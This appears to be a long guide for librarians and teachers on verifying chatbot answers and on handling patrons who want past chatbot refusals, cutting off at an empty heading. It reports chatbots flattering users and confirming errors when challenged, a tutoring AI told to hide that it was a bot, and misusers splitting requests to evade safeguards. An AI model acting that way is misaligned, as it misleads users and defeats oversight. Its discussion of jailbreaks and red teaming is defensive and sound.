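In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models questions based on the British government's website, gov.uk. They found that accuracy varied widely and that the models wrote at length and rarely declined to answer. Getting an answer from a chatbot is therefore a poor sign that the answer is correct. Longer answers also usually make more claims, which leaves more room for error. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, going from 12 claims to 24 raises the chance of at least one error from 46% to 71%. A librarian or teacher who asks for a shorter answer will usually have fewer claims to check.

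### Why asking the chatbot again is a weak check

The easiest check, asking the AI "Are you sure?", can fail to catch an error. Carnegie Mellon University Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which someone asked ScottAI, an AI agent that answers questions for the libraries, whether they offered an audiobook streaming service. ScottAI said they did, and repeated the answer when the user questioned it. The answer was wrong because the agent had found a 2019 news article and treated it as current.

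Challenging ScottAI's answer achieved nothing because the second question didn't give it a better source. Someone who checked the answer by following its link could also have missed the problem, because the article was genuine and came from the libraries' own news pages. Only its date showed the problem. Checking the current list of services or asking a member of staff would have settled the matter.

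Other chatbots agree with users too easily. The Library of Virginia warns that AI tools tend to flatter people and agree with their positions. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with either a more or a less agreeable chatbot, and those who used the less agreeable one moved from wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones more often. A user may therefore talk a chatbot out of a correct answer by sounding doubtful, or get it to confirm a mistake by sounding certain.

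Suppose a chatbot's claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and that, when asked again, the chatbot repeats a wrong answer 80% of the time and a right one 98% of the time. If the second answer matches the first, the chance of an error falls only to about 4%. Confirmation from an independent source that contradicts nine in ten wrong claims and confirms every true one would lower it from 5% to about 0.5%.

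Asking a chatbot the same question again is useful when the answers conflict, because at least one of them must be wrong. A chatbot from another company is a somewhat better check, but it may have learned from the same web pages or found them in its search. It usually helps more to ask the first chatbot where a claim comes from and then read that source.

Carnegie Mellon has since connected ScottAI to live systems such as the library catalogue. Librarians try to make it fail with questions from their own subjects, and its developer, the librarian Haoyong Lan, traces each weak answer to its cause. This testing has sometimes exposed outdated pages on the libraries' website. Staff can correct those pages, which also helps people who never use ScottAI.

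### References that do not exist

A librarian can spend an hour searching for a book or article that a chatbot invented, even though a reference ought to be the easiest claim to check.

According to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, the Library of Virginia estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT had written 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those emails contain invented references, so the figure does not measure how often references are invented. It also leaves out questions that people ask in person or by phone. Paul's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* misreported it as 15% of all reference questions, an error that anyone could catch by checking the original article.

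People can also ask for a title that AI invented without having used AI themselves. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist but were credited to real authors, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*. The freelancer who produced the list told 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the results. People then came to Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, to ask for the fake titles. If he had asked whether they got the title from ChatGPT, they could truthfully have said no.

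AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, advice for staff of a library chat service in British Columbia, recommends a gentler question, "Can you tell me more about how you found out about this resource?", which lets the person explain without accusing them. AskAway also suggests using a search engine to confirm that an item exists before looking for a copy. The librarian should look for a page from the publisher or journal, because an AI summary at the top of the search results could repeat the invented reference.

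Invented references are hard to spot because many of their details can be real. One AskAway user wanted an article from the Journal of African American Studies. The journal, volume and issue all existed, and the named author was a real scholar, but no article matched all of these details.

Librarians can rule out some things more firmly than others. A journal article is the easiest, because a librarian can open the issue it is supposed to be in and check. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in Sheffield, did this for a colleague who could not find two references from a published paper, and saw different articles in their place. She then searched for the rest of the paper's references and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist, Retraction Watch reports.

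A book is slightly harder to check. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, Kristan searches his own library's catalogue, then WorldCat, which combines library catalogues from around the world. If an ordinary book is in neither, he suspects AI invented it. But a real home-made magazine or old broadcast might also be missing from both.

Unpublished records are the hardest to check. Only one copy of a letter from 1790 may exist, and it could be in an unlisted box or another archive. Staff can look in every likely place without proving that it isn't somewhere else. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, accepts that she can't give definitive proof and describes telling people "here’s where I’d expect to find it, and I’m not seeing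 it". This is honest, and it shows the person where a real reference would normally appear.

Some patrons don't believe a librarian who can't find a source that a chatbot gave them. Alison Macrina, who directs the Library Freedom Project, told 404 Media that librarians report patrons becoming defensive about a chatbot's recommendations, although her evidence was early results from the project's openly sceptical survey. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs large archives, felt the need to say publicly that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. The suspicion is understandable, because the chatbot gave the patron a title, an author and a page number, and the librarian found nothing.

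It may help for the librarian and the patron to search together, so that the patron sees the journal issue for herself. The librarian can then ask what she hoped the article would tell her and look for a real one on the subject. The librarian also has to stop at some point, because searching for a document that doesn't exist leaves less time to help other people. The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to check their sources first and disclose when one came from AI, and it expected to limit how long its staff spend on verification. A limit seems fair if staff apply it to all difficult searches and say where they looked. Refusing every question that sounds as if ChatGPT wrote it would be unfair to people who used ChatGPT only to improve their English.

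It is unclear how much of a librarian's week goes to checking AI answers. Jinio and Lastimosa conclude in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?* that reference work is shifting towards verification and repair, but they rely on 19 comments from Reddit.

### Invented cases in court filings

An invented reference does more damage in court. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI fabrications, which held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Law360 Canada found that people without lawyers had submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions.

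A librarian might well meet people preparing a court case without a lawyer, since a public library is an obvious place to do it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports from Charlotin's data that, by March 2026, American courts had ordered at least 24 people without lawyers to pay money for misusing AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison (2025) quotes, calls it a scandal that free and cheap AI tools have let down so many people who cannot afford a lawyer.

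Charlotin logged fewer cases each quarter in 2026, from 462 in the first to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. But his database can include only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so a person who lost because of an unnoticed one would not appear in it.

Better models may also leave errors that are harder to see. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, distinguishes four mistakes. The cited case may not exist, it may not support the point, a later court may have overturned it, or the argument may harm the person making it. A helper can check whether an American case exists with the project's free Citation Lookup. If it does, she can open it and help the person look for the passage it supposedly contains.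 Checking whether the case is still good law usually takes a paid database, which a law library may have. Only a lawyer can judge whether the argument could harm the person making it.

Answers from paid, specialised tools still need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before they answer. Those tools are now fairly old, but the library also describes how a fake case got into trusted databases. In 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and he attached one of the fake cases to his opinion as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the leading American legal databases, initially included its full text and added links from it to other fake cases. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image of the case and added disclaimers.

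Courts have started to require checks. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that people who file documents must verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Someone who brings a chatbot's draft of a court filing to a Florida library therefore needs to know about this rule, and where to find legal aid, before filing.

### When experts check every message

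The strongest evidence that people can supervise AI well comes from a school mathematics trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform, ran the trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools.

Whenever a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 of the students a pre-written hint. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform randomly assigned each session to have its messages written by the tutor or drafted by LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini adapted for teaching. The tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM draft before the student saw it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

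Tutors sent 76.4% of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted either unchanged or with a change of one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. Their other edits were mostly about teaching. Of all edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking questions after a student had understood, and 19.5% changed the tone. A review found no harmful messages and five factual errors, about 0.1% of the drafts. But the reviewers examined the drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count may omit errors that tutors approved.

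| Success after help | Written hint | Tutor alone | AI drafts checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row attracted most attention because it suggests that students learned something they could use on new material. Students did 5.5 percentage points better with AI drafts than with tutors alone, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The interval includes zero, so the two methods may be equally good, though the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the AI-supported sessions were better. The trial may slightly understate the AI's benefit, because tutors worked in both kinds of session and reported that they learned new ways to ask questions from seeing the AI's. The trial did not follow students for long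 enough to show whether the gains lasted.

A librarian at a busy desk should not expect the same result. The platform gave LearnLM the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. The tutors knew the subject, ten of the 17 had taught for more than ten years, and they could check a short message about algebra in seconds by reading it. When the woman with the appeal letter asks about savings limits, the chatbot has no such help, and the librarian may know no more about them than she does. The answer might run to a page, and the next person in the queue could be a child with a bad fever or a man with a tax form.

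The trial also doesn't show how well the tutors caught errors. Nobody planted mistakes for them to find, and no students used LearnLM without supervision. There were so few known errors that a tutor who approved everything would usually have been right.

Helpers should also be more open than the trial's AI, which was instructed not to let students know it was a bot, although the researchers had told students beforehand that tutors might use AI. Someone who asks a question at a help desk needs to know if the answer came from a chatbot, because this affects how carefully she will check it at home.

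### Helpers who trust the tool too much

After the trial, 82.4% of the tutors named supporting several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but each extra conversation leaves less attention for checking the next draft. A person who has approved three out of four drafts without changes may also start to expect the next one to be fine. Helpers, like the people they help, are prone to overreliance, which means accepting AI answers more often than their accuracy warrants.

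*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested this with ASHAs, community health workers in India who advise families on matters such as vaccination. On straightforward questions, they followed 84.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. Although they knew the field, they could only partly tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

If the volunteer with the appeal letter accepted wrong claims at that rate, he would catch about four errors in ten. The chance of an error among the four claims that matter would then fall from 18.5% to about 11%, compared with 2% after a good check. The comparison is loose because the rate comes from health advice rather than benefits letters, but it shows how much more he would catch by looking claims up than by judging whether they sound right.

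The health workers also seemed to agree faster when the chatbot was friendly, while one worker slowed down to make comparisons when the correct answer came in an official style. More experienced and better-educated workers appeared less likely to follow bad advice, though the study reports this only as a descriptive pattern.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), ordinary users who trusted a chatbot more did better when its first answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. Simply telling helpers to trust AI less would therefore lead them to reject good answers as well as bad ones. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial that similarly found a chatbot could help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate.

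A helper can protect herself by committing to an answer before she sees the chatbot's. If she thinks the deadline is a month and the chatbot gives 60 days, the disagreement will make her look it up. When she has no idea, she should check, since she has nothing to compare the chatbot's answer with. She can also ask a colleague to look at the source without first telling him what the chatbot wrote. None of these habits has been tested much directly at a library desk, but they take little effort.

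### When an error gets through

Even checks that catch nine errors in ten will miss some. Suppose the volunteer learns on Thursday that the deadline he confirmed on Monday was wrong, because he had read the rule for a different benefit. He should call the woman that day, make clear that he is correcting a mistake, and tell her what was wrong, what the right date is and where he found it. A manager who worries about liability may prefer to say nothing, but then the woman would go on relying on the wrong date.

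He also owes her help with the consequences. If the deadline has passed, he can ring the office with her and ask whether it accepts late appeals. He can give her a signed note of what he told her and when, which may help her explain the delay. If she has already lost money, he should tell his manager and refer her to an adviser independent of the library. If the mistake was only in a recipe, an apology the next time she comes in may be enough.

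A correction needs checking as carefully as the original answer. When Retraction Watch asked the author about the 12 missing references in her paper, she supplied a new list of 21, of which it could verify only four. The references in her third list appeared to be real. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that he had quoted non-existent passages in a court filing. In his correction, he took out the quotation marks but still described the cases inaccurately, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Both had changed the text without going back to the sources. The same thing happens when someone asks a chatbot to fix its own mistake and pastes in the result.

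Other people may have received the same wrong answer. If the volunteer took the date from a leaflet, the library should withdraw the leaflet and put up a notice. The Chicago Sun-Times had to correct its reading list in public. In its first statement, carried by Connecticut Public (2025), the paper explained that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the list. Within hours, the head of its parent company confirmed that AI had been involved, named the syndicate that supplied the section, and admitted that the paper should have told readers the section came from outside. Subscribers did not have to pay for that edition, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There’s Just One Problem*. The correction was fairly good but could not reach everyone, and people were still asking Kristan for the books months later.

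This is particularly hard for libraries, because they protect privacy by not recording who asked what. The volunteer can't ring the woman on Thursday if nobody kept her number. For a high-stakes question, he could ask before she leaves whether she wants the library to keep her number until the deadline passes, separate from any note of what she asked, and then destroy it. If she declines, the slip of paper matters more, because it has the name of the office she can ring to confirm the date herself.

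## When someone wants to get past a chatbot's refusal

When a chatbot refuses to answer, people may ask a helper for a way round the refusal. Some only need to ask a clearer question. Others want help with a jailbreak, an attempt to make an AI tool produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Helpers who suspect everyone will turn away people with good reasons for asking, but if they treat every refusal as a glitch, they may eventually help someone do serious damage.

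### Where the refusal comes from

Three obstacles can look the same to the user. The chatbot may have refused a harmless request by mistake, the library's or school's filter may have blocked the page, or the provider's safeguard may have correctly stopped a request that could lead to serious harm.

The filter is the easiest to recognise. It usually stops a page from loading and shows a notice from the library, the school or the filtering company, whereas a chatbot's refusal appears as a reply in the conversation. Staff can often look up why the filter blocked the page.

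A mistaken refusal is hard to tell from a correct one because the chatbot may use the same words for both. The chatbot has little information beyond what the person typed, and a parent worried about a toddler might ask the same question about poisonous plants as someone planning to poison a person. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules.

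A refusal is weak evidence against the person who got it. Suppose 10,000 requests on a sensitive subject include ten dangerous ones, and a safeguard stops nine of the ten along with 1% of the harmless requests. It will refuse about 109 requests, of which about 100 are harmless. If dangerous requests are rare enough, even a good safeguard will mostly refuse innocent people. The safeguard in this example is still useful, since it lets only one dangerous request through.

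Some refusals have little to do with serious harm, and the user may not need a jailbreak to get around them. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content for everyone, including adults who write lawful romance novels, but a novelist can use another provider's tool if that provider allows such scenes. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can prove his age.

### What a helper can do about it

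A helper can deal with most refusals by taking these steps in order, stopping as soon as one works:

1. Ask what the person wants to do with the answer.
2. Help the person restate the request truthfully, with its real context.
3. Try an ordinary source or an expert.
4. If the work really needs the chatbot, look for a scheme through which the provider gives vetted users more access.
5. Otherwise decline, and say why.

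Any good reference interview includes asking about the person's purpose, and the person may choose not to answer. He can still use the library's books and databases, but the helper will know less about what to recommend. If his answer suggests that someone is in danger, the helper has to stop and consider whom to tell.

Restating a request is legitimate when everything in the new version is true. The extra context gives the chatbot a better basis for deciding, and the decision remains the provider's. If the chatbot still refuses an honest and complete request, the helper should move on to other sources, which are often better anyway because someone would have had to check the chatbot's answer against them.

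Vetted access suits people whose regular work involves dangerous subjects. People can apply to use Anthropic's products with adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A freelancer hired by a shop to test its network might qualify for the first. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allows the company to grant specific partners exceptions case by case, sometimes with a written agreement. Each exception covers only the approved use. A helper can find the application page but should not vouch for credentials she can't confirm. Applying will rarely be worth the trouble for someone with a single question.

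When nothing else works, the helper can decline and give honest reasons without accusing anyone: "I won't help you get around this, because someone could get hurt and you could lose your account." Offering to look for something else keeps the conversation going.

### A nurse, a novelist and a teenager

A nurse who wants to recognise an overdose on her ward asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and it gives her the number of a crisis line instead. The refusal is a mistake in her case, but an understandable one, because someone thinking about suicide might type the same words. The helper can suggest that she explain her job and ask for what she needs, such as the early signs of an overdose and when to call for help.

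If the chatbot refuses again, it does her little harm, because her hospital probably has a clinical reference work and she can ring a poison centre. She should use them even if the chatbot answers, because a wrong figure could kill a patient. If someone has already taken too much, she should ring the poison centre immediately instead of asking the chatbot.

She could be asking for herself, whatever her job is. If she seems distressed, the helper should ask her directly whether she is thinking about suicide and stay with her while they contact a crisis line.

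Suppose a novelist wants a character to poison a dinner guest, and a chatbot refuses to give him a method that works. His purpose is lawful, but the method would be just as useful to someone who wasn't writing a novel, so the safeguard has probably worked as intended. A librarian can ask him what the scene needs, since readers can believe in a poisoning without learning how to carry one out. The chatbot may still discuss how the other guests would react or how a detective would question the cook. The librarian can also find him trial reports and memoirs by forensic scientists.

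Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, which might cover a novelist's work. Google decides when to make an exception, and the policy doesn't explain how to ask for one.

A 16-year-old boy wants a public librarian to turn off the internet filter, which has blocked a website about coming out as gay. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires American schools and libraries to filter certain images if they accept federal discounts on internet access. *CIPA*, a document from USAC, the body that handles the discounts, defines a minor as anyone under 17. Staff may disable the filter for adults, but that permission doesn't cover him.

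She can still help him by having the site unblocked and leaving the filter on. According to American Libraries' *Filtering and the First Amendment* (2013), authorised staff may unblock a suitable site for a user of any age if the filter has blocked it wrongly. The law requires libraries to block obscene images, child pornography and, for minors, sexually explicit images that lack serious value for them, but not text. She only needs the site's address, and he doesn't have to tell her why he wants to read it.

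Libraries set different age limits for unfiltered internet access. In Colorado, Arapahoe Library District's *Acceptable Use of Library Technology* lets people aged 17 and over ask staff to remove the filter temporarily. Austin Public Library's *Acceptable Use of Internet & Public Computers* reserves unfiltered computers for people aged 18 and over, but lets any customer fill in a form asking staff to review a blocked site.

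If the filter is on the boy's school laptop, only the school can change it, and he may have to wait. In a 2012 survey of school librarians described in American Libraries, 27% said their schools unblocked sites within hours, and 20% said it took a week or longer. The public librarian could find him a book in the meantime.

If he instead wants to get past the limits that ChatGPT sets for teenagers, the librarian should not lend him an adult's account. Those limits are OpenAI's safeguards, and the company prohibits using its services to expose minors to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. The librarian can still help him find reliable information written for his age.

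### Intellectual freedom and complicity

Librarians have a serious argument for helping people get past refusals. Adults may look for lawful information without giving reasons, so a librarian does not ask a man why he is borrowing a book about poisons. Most such readers are harmless, and she would be bad at guessing which ones are not. Questions would also drive away people with private needs, such as a woman who wants to know whether her husband is poisoning her. If a company's chatbot withholds lawful information, helping someone get it looks like ordinary library work.

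The American Library Association partly supports this view in its AI guidance. It defends people's right to seek information, and warns that AI development is controlled by a few companies whose incentives do not align with intellectual freedom. It also opposes AI tools that suppress library materials in ways that undermine that freedom. A librarian could reasonably question whether a cautious company should decide what her patrons learn.

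A right to seek information doesn't include a right to get it from a particular chatbot. If a bookshop won't sell a man a book, a librarian can find him another copy, but she doesn't help him break into the stockroom. Intellectual freedom gives her a strong reason to keep looking for what someone needs, but much less reason to bypass a chatbot's safeguard.

The argument against helping is that a helper who knowingly removes a barrier to harm is complicit if the harm follows. Her share of the responsibility depends on what she knew, how much her help contributed and how bad the result was. A common reply is that the information is online anyway. If so, her help mattered less, but the person also has less need of the chatbot. She will rarely know how much difference a tailored answer would make, because finding out would take experiments.

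Complicity doesn't explain what would be wrong with showing the nurse a jailbreak, since her question leads to no harm. A better objection is that she may be able to use the method on other subjects and teach it to other people. The helper can judge her question about painkillers but not every later use of the method. This is a good reason to refuse even when the immediate request is innocent, particularly as the nurse can get her answer elsewhere.

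### The comparison with internet filters

American law on library filters is a useful test of both arguments because it already lets staff remove a barrier when an adult asks. CIPA allows an authorised person to disable the filter for an adult's "bona fide research or other lawful purpose". USAC gives the example of a sign-in page where the adult only has to affirm such a purpose. According to the FCC, the federal communications regulator, the law does not require anyone to track internet use, so the library doesn't have to record what the adult then reads.

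The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three in 2003. *United States v. American Library Association (2003)*, an encyclopedia article from Middle Tennessee State University, describes how two of the six justices relied mainly on librarians' power to disable the filters. Justice Kennedy accepted the law on the understanding that librarians would unblock material for adults "without significant delay". Justice Breyer thought that asking a librarian to do so was no more of a burden than requesting a book from closed stacks. Justice Souter, who dissented, compared filtering to cutting pages out of an encyclopedia.

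This supports the argument from intellectual freedom, since an adult only has to ask. It also counts against a very strict view of complicity. Most people would not blame a librarian for disabling a filter for an adult who then looked at something illegal, unless he had told her his plan. What she knew or should have noticed therefore matters a great deal.

Even library filters are not always lifted when adults ask. In 2012 a federal court in Washington State upheld a library's policy of sometimes refusing adults' requests to unblock lawful sites. In American Libraries, Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association argued that the judge overlooked the condition on which the Supreme Court had upheld the law. Arapahoe's staff may also take up to one business day to remove a filter, which could be too long for someone who has to submit a form that afternoon.

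A chatbot's safeguards differ from a library's filter in several ways. The library controls its own filter, and Congress has expressly authorised staff to turn it off, but a chatbot's safeguards belong to the provider, whose terms forbid bypassing them. The 2003 case was decided under the First Amendment, which restricts public libraries because they are part of government but does not oblige a private company to answer a question.

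A chatbot's refusal also differs from CIPA's filters, which keep people from seeing certain images that already exist. A chatbot can write something new for one person's plan, correct their mistakes and answer their next question, so the main risk may be to somebody who never enters the library.

Finally, a librarian cannot tell how much a jailbreak will unlock, whereas she knows what disabling a filter does and can turn the filter back on. Anthropic explains that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour, while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity.

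The law on library internet filters therefore doesn't justify helping people jailbreak chatbots, but it does support a complaint about providers. Two justices accepted filters because adults would have a quick, legitimate way past them. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is vetted access, but that serves specialists and approved partners and does little for a nurse who needs one question answered that evening. Libraries could reasonably press providers for a faster way to challenge mistaken refusals. The American Library Association has already committed to advocating directly with AI developers.

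### What providers' terms forbid

Four major American providers forbid bypassing safeguards, though their wording and penalties differ. Anthropic and OpenAI do so in their usage policies, Google in its policy on prohibited uses, and Microsoft (2025) in the terms for its Copilot chatbot.

| Provider | What the terms forbid | What the account holder risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Intentionally bypassing guardrails without its prior authorisation | A warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |
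| OpenAI | Circumventing its safeguards, and unsolicited safety testing | Loss of access or other penalties |
| Google | Circumventing abuse protections or safety filters | For repeated violations, limits on AI tools or the whole Google account |
| Microsoft | "Jailbreaking" and prompt-based manipulation | Loss of Copilot and potentially all other Microsoft services, without notice |

These rules are part of a contract. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, incorporate its usage policy, so anyone who opens an account agrees not to jailbreak the tool, even without reading the policy.

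The last two penalties in the table could be much worse than losing access to a chatbot. A jobseeker may keep his email, CV and photographs in one Google account, and employers may be writing to him there. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get round its protections, and notifies people when it confirms a violation. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft let people ask for a review, but the jobseeker could miss an interview while he waits.

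The penalty for a jailbreak attempt falls on the account holder. If a helper tries one on a patron's account, the patron may lose the account. If the library has unwisely set up a shared login, one person's attempt could shut out everyone else.

A helper can also break these terms without bypassing anything. Anthropic forbids giving a banned person access through another account, so a volunteer who logs a banned patron in to her own account would break that rule. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk output, including legal documents prepared with Claude for someone else to sign or file. If a volunteer has Claude write a woman's benefits appeal, a qualified person may need to review it. Using Claude to explain a decision that a qualified person has already given the woman is exempt.

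### Whether a jailbreak is a crime

It is unclear whether bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is itself a crime in the United States. The main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The law doesn't explain what these terms mean, as EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) points out, and courts have split over what they cover. EFF, a digital-rights group, has campaigned for years to narrow the law.

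The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the ruling means people who have some access to a computer system aren't liable under the law merely for using that access in ways the owner dislikes. This seems to help someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through her own account.

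In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, draws the opposite conclusion from the same ruling. The Court asked whether a technological gate was up or down. In his view, a chatbot's restrictions are such a gate, and someone who deliberately gets past them to obtain forbidden content has accessed the system without authorisation. He acknowledges that a court might first ask whether a restriction is a real barrier or only a "speed bump". He also acknowledges that the value of the information obtained, which can affect how serious the offence is, is hard to determine.

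*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) considers it a stretch to call a jailbreak hacking, because the user hasn't bypassed actual code restrictions or faked a password. That seems the more natural reading when someone types a question into her own account and gets an answer the company didn't want her to have. But this is a legal argument rather than a ruling, so a helper can't promise anyone that a court will agree. Using the chatbot's output to break into somebody else's computer may well be a crime even if the jailbreak isn't.

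Researchers who test AI systems in good faith face the same uncertainty. Copyright law separately forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, and in October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for AI research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said the ban did not cover the proposed research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that this statement is not an exemption and that such research still has no clear legal safe harbour.

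A librarian who is asked whether jailbreaking is legal should say that it probably breaks the provider's contract and that the user could lose their account. The librarian should add that lawyers disagree about whether it could also break the anti-hacking law.

### What library and school rules cover

National library guidance gives staff little direct help with jailbreaks. Neither the American Library Association's AI guidance nor the staff guide from its public library division mentions them. The division's policy template forbids staff to use AI for illegal activities, but that rule doesn't cover patrons or lawful jailbreaks.

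The American Library Association's principle against using AI to harm others still covers deliberate misuse. A desk assistant who can't tell whether a refusal was a mistake can follow the association's staff guide and refer the person to a librarian or specialist.

Some local rules are more direct. Arapahoe Library District prohibits manipulating AI tools "to bypass security measures, gain unauthorized access to data, or perform unintended actions". A person who breaks the rule can lose library privileges. The ban on "unintended actions" is too broad if taken literally, since people constantly get chatbots to do things nobody intended. Austin Public Library bans attempts to evade security measures but does not mention AI, so a patron could fairly think the ban covers only the library's computers and network.

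The closest federal requirement for American schools comes from the filter law. USAC requires schools that receive its discounts to have an internet safety policy that addresses "hacking" and other unlawful online activities by minors, and to teach pupils about appropriate online behaviour. Lawyers disagree about whether a jailbreak is hacking, so a school should not rely on that word to explain its rule to pupils.

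A library or school could adopt a short policy that staff will help people find lawful information that a chatbot has refused to give, and will correct mistakes in the institution's own filter, but will not help anyone defeat a provider's safeguards.

### Teaching about safeguards

Pupils will hear about jailbreaks whether or not a teacher mentions them. A class can learn what they are, why companies try to prevent them and why their safeguards sometimes fail, without learning how to carry one out.

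A real example helps explain why safeguards exist. Before launching a tool that let its AI operate a computer, Anthropic tested it and found it could help people produce and spread spam. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the response, which included new detection methods and the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. Students could discuss what they would have done, and who would have received the spam if Anthropic hadn't tested the tool.

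Students can learn why safeguards fail by acting as one. The teacher gives them printed cards with ambiguous but harmless questions, such as which mushrooms in a garden are poisonous, and they decide from the wording alone whether to answer or refuse. They will probably disagree. The teacher can then reveal who was asking, for example a child whose dog has eaten something, and let the class count its mistakes.

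Older students can compare the error rates of two safeguards. The one in the earlier example stopped nine of the ten dangerous requests and refused about 100 harmless ones. A looser version might stop seven and refuse only 20 harmless requests. Students can argue about which version they would choose for insults and which for weapons. No setting removes both kinds of error, and people keep finding wordings that the designers did not expect.

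A live demonstration on a commercial chatbot is a bad idea, even with a trivial target. OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic requires authorisation beforehand. The teacher could put the school's access at risk as well as her own, because the school may be a party to the contract. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover certain Anthropic services, treat either the teacher or the school as the customer, and a teacher needs authority to accept them on the school's behalf. Thirty people would also learn a method that may work on more serious targets.

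Professionals mostly do need to see attacks to understand defences. Companies need people who are good at *red teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues for protecting researchers who do this in good faith, since providers' policies generally forbid even some legal inputs. But most pupils will never do this work, and it is enough for them to know that a safeguard can fail, so that they don't assume an answer is safe just because the chatbot gave it. A keen student can start with a computer-security course or a company's bug-bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws within agreed limits.

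If a teacher leaves out the methods, students can still look them up and may find the lesson evasive. She can tell them that she is leaving something out and why. Whether such lessons make students more careful or only more curious has not been tested, so a teacher who tries one should ask the students afterwards what they took from it.

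## How helpers raise or lower the risk of misuse

A helper who never tampers with a chatbot's safeguards can still make misuse easier. Suppose a man asks a digital navigator to help him use ChatGPT to polish an email that asks a bank's customers to confirm their account details. This may be part of his job, but if he doesn't work for the bank, she may be helping him defraud the customers. She has also read the email, which nobody would have done if he had written it at home, so she can ask him who will receive it.

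### What a helper adds and what she notices

When helpers lend laptops or set up accounts, they give people access to AI tools they might not otherwise have had, and a few of those people will mean harm. Helpers' lessons also increase what a person can do, which is called uplift. The same lessons help whether he is writing to the council or trying to defraud someone. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved fairly simple tasks such as translation, which many newcomers also want to learn at a library.

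A helper also sees things a chatbot can't. She may notice that the man can't name the bank he claims to work for, or that he closes the chat window when someone walks past. She can ask what the email is for and decline to help further. Someone who expects that question may never bring the plan to the library.

She will mostly catch careless people, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes this point about biology, where openly malicious users are often unsophisticated because skilled ones make their requests look beneficial. Some also split a task into smaller requests. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user or group, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the requests came in smaller pieces. A navigator could likewise help with one innocent-looking piece on Tuesday, and her colleague with another on Thursday.

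### A simple model

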